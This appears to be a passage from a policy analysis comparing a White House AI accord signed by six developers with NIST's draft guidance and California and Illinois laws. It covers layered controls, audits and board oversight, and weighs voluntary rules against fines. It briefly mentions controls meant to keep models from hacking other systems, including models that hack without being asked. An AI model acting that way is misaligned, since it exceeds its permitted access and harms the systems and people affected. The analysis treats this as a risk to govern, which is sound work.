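- controls inside the company to monitor models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and to keep the models from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
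- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord gives an outsider a definite role and makes the company's board responsible, neither of which NIST's second draft does. It also covers models that hack systems without anyone asking them to, a danger the institute had excluded.

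In most other respects the draft recommends far more than the four layers, which do not include threat profiles, protection of weights, a decision to delay a risky release, legal protection for outside researchers or a public report. The layers also do not specify how good a control has to be. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. Two companies could pass their audits after being tested for very different things. Neither the draft nor the Accord sets a limit on acceptable risk.

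All of the six companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 promises. After studying those promises, Wang and colleagues recommended that future ones be precise, suit each company's role and let the public check them. The Accord asks for "robust" controls without defining them, and Nvidia, whose main business is chips, signed the same text as Anthropic. Audit reports go to the board, and companies have no duty to publish them. The external audit is still an improvement on 2023, even if outsiders may never see the results. Illinois law, by contrast, sets rules for publishing audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

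The most consequential line may be a promise that the companies will meet to "establish standards and best practices". If the six leading American developers agree on a practice, it will be easy to describe as an industry-consensus best practice, the phrase used in California and Illinois law. The companies would then be writing the best practices that state law asks them to consider. NIST took two rounds of public comment on its draft, but the companies have no obligation to consult anyone.

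The Accord also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), written soon after the signing, describes the approach as corporate self-policing. It is too early to tell whether the companies have done what they agreed to.

### The case for and against voluntary guidance

Supporters of voluntary guidance say that it is quick, because an agency can publish advice without waiting for a legislature and revise it as models change. The evidence on speed favors promises by companies but gives little support to agency guidance. The companies signed the Accord in one day, and frameworks were due within nine months under the Seoul promises. By October 2025, California had enacted SB 53, while NIST had still not finalized AI 800-1, whose second draft closed for comment in March.

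Expertise is a better argument for voluntary guidance. California lawmakers could require a company to set thresholds for dangerous abilities, but they were not going to explain how to choose a proxy task or run an uplift study. SaferAI's scores suggest that such detail would help with risk analysis, which includes setting tolerances and measuring danger. A framework that combined the best passages from all twelve companies' frameworks would score only 39 percent in that area. The companies may not know how to do this part well, and good guidance could teach them.

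In governance, which covers audits, risk officers and board oversight, the best passages would score 75 percent, while the median company scored 20 percent. Banks and nuclear operators have used these methods for decades, and some AI companies already promise them. The other companies need a reason to adopt them more than they need instructions. The Accord addresses this gap but relies on the same voluntary cooperation that has left it open.

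Supporters also argue that law can adopt voluntary practices once people have tried them. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and two years later California was requiring large developers to have one. The legislature would have found it much harder to require such a document if no company had ever written one. That law adopted the companies' practice, but no state law so far shows any influence from NIST's more detailed draft.

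The best argument against voluntary guidance is that a company loses nothing by ignoring it. The White House scores fit this argument, since companies did best on promises that were easy to keep or good for sales. They did badly on protecting weights and on rewarding outsiders who find flaws, averaging 34 percent on the latter. But fines may not work better. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company its main duties cover, and Illinois's maximum of $3 million is 0.6 percent. For the largest developers, either fine would be trivial unless the state proved many violations. Wang and colleagues found little evidence comparing voluntary and mandatory rules for AI, and the state laws are too new to have supplied much.

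The evidence clearly supports critics who say companies can easily drop voluntary commitments. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, xAI removed its thresholds, and Google DeepMind made its own vaguer. One of its thresholds had described AI that could double the pace of progress in AI research compared with 2020 to 2024, and the new wording is only "substantially accelerating". Governments drop voluntary projects too, as the unfinished NIST draft shows. A law is harder to repeal than a company policy is to rewrite, but under SB 53 the company still writes the policy that the law enforces, so a legal duty to follow it offers limited protection against a weaker version next year.
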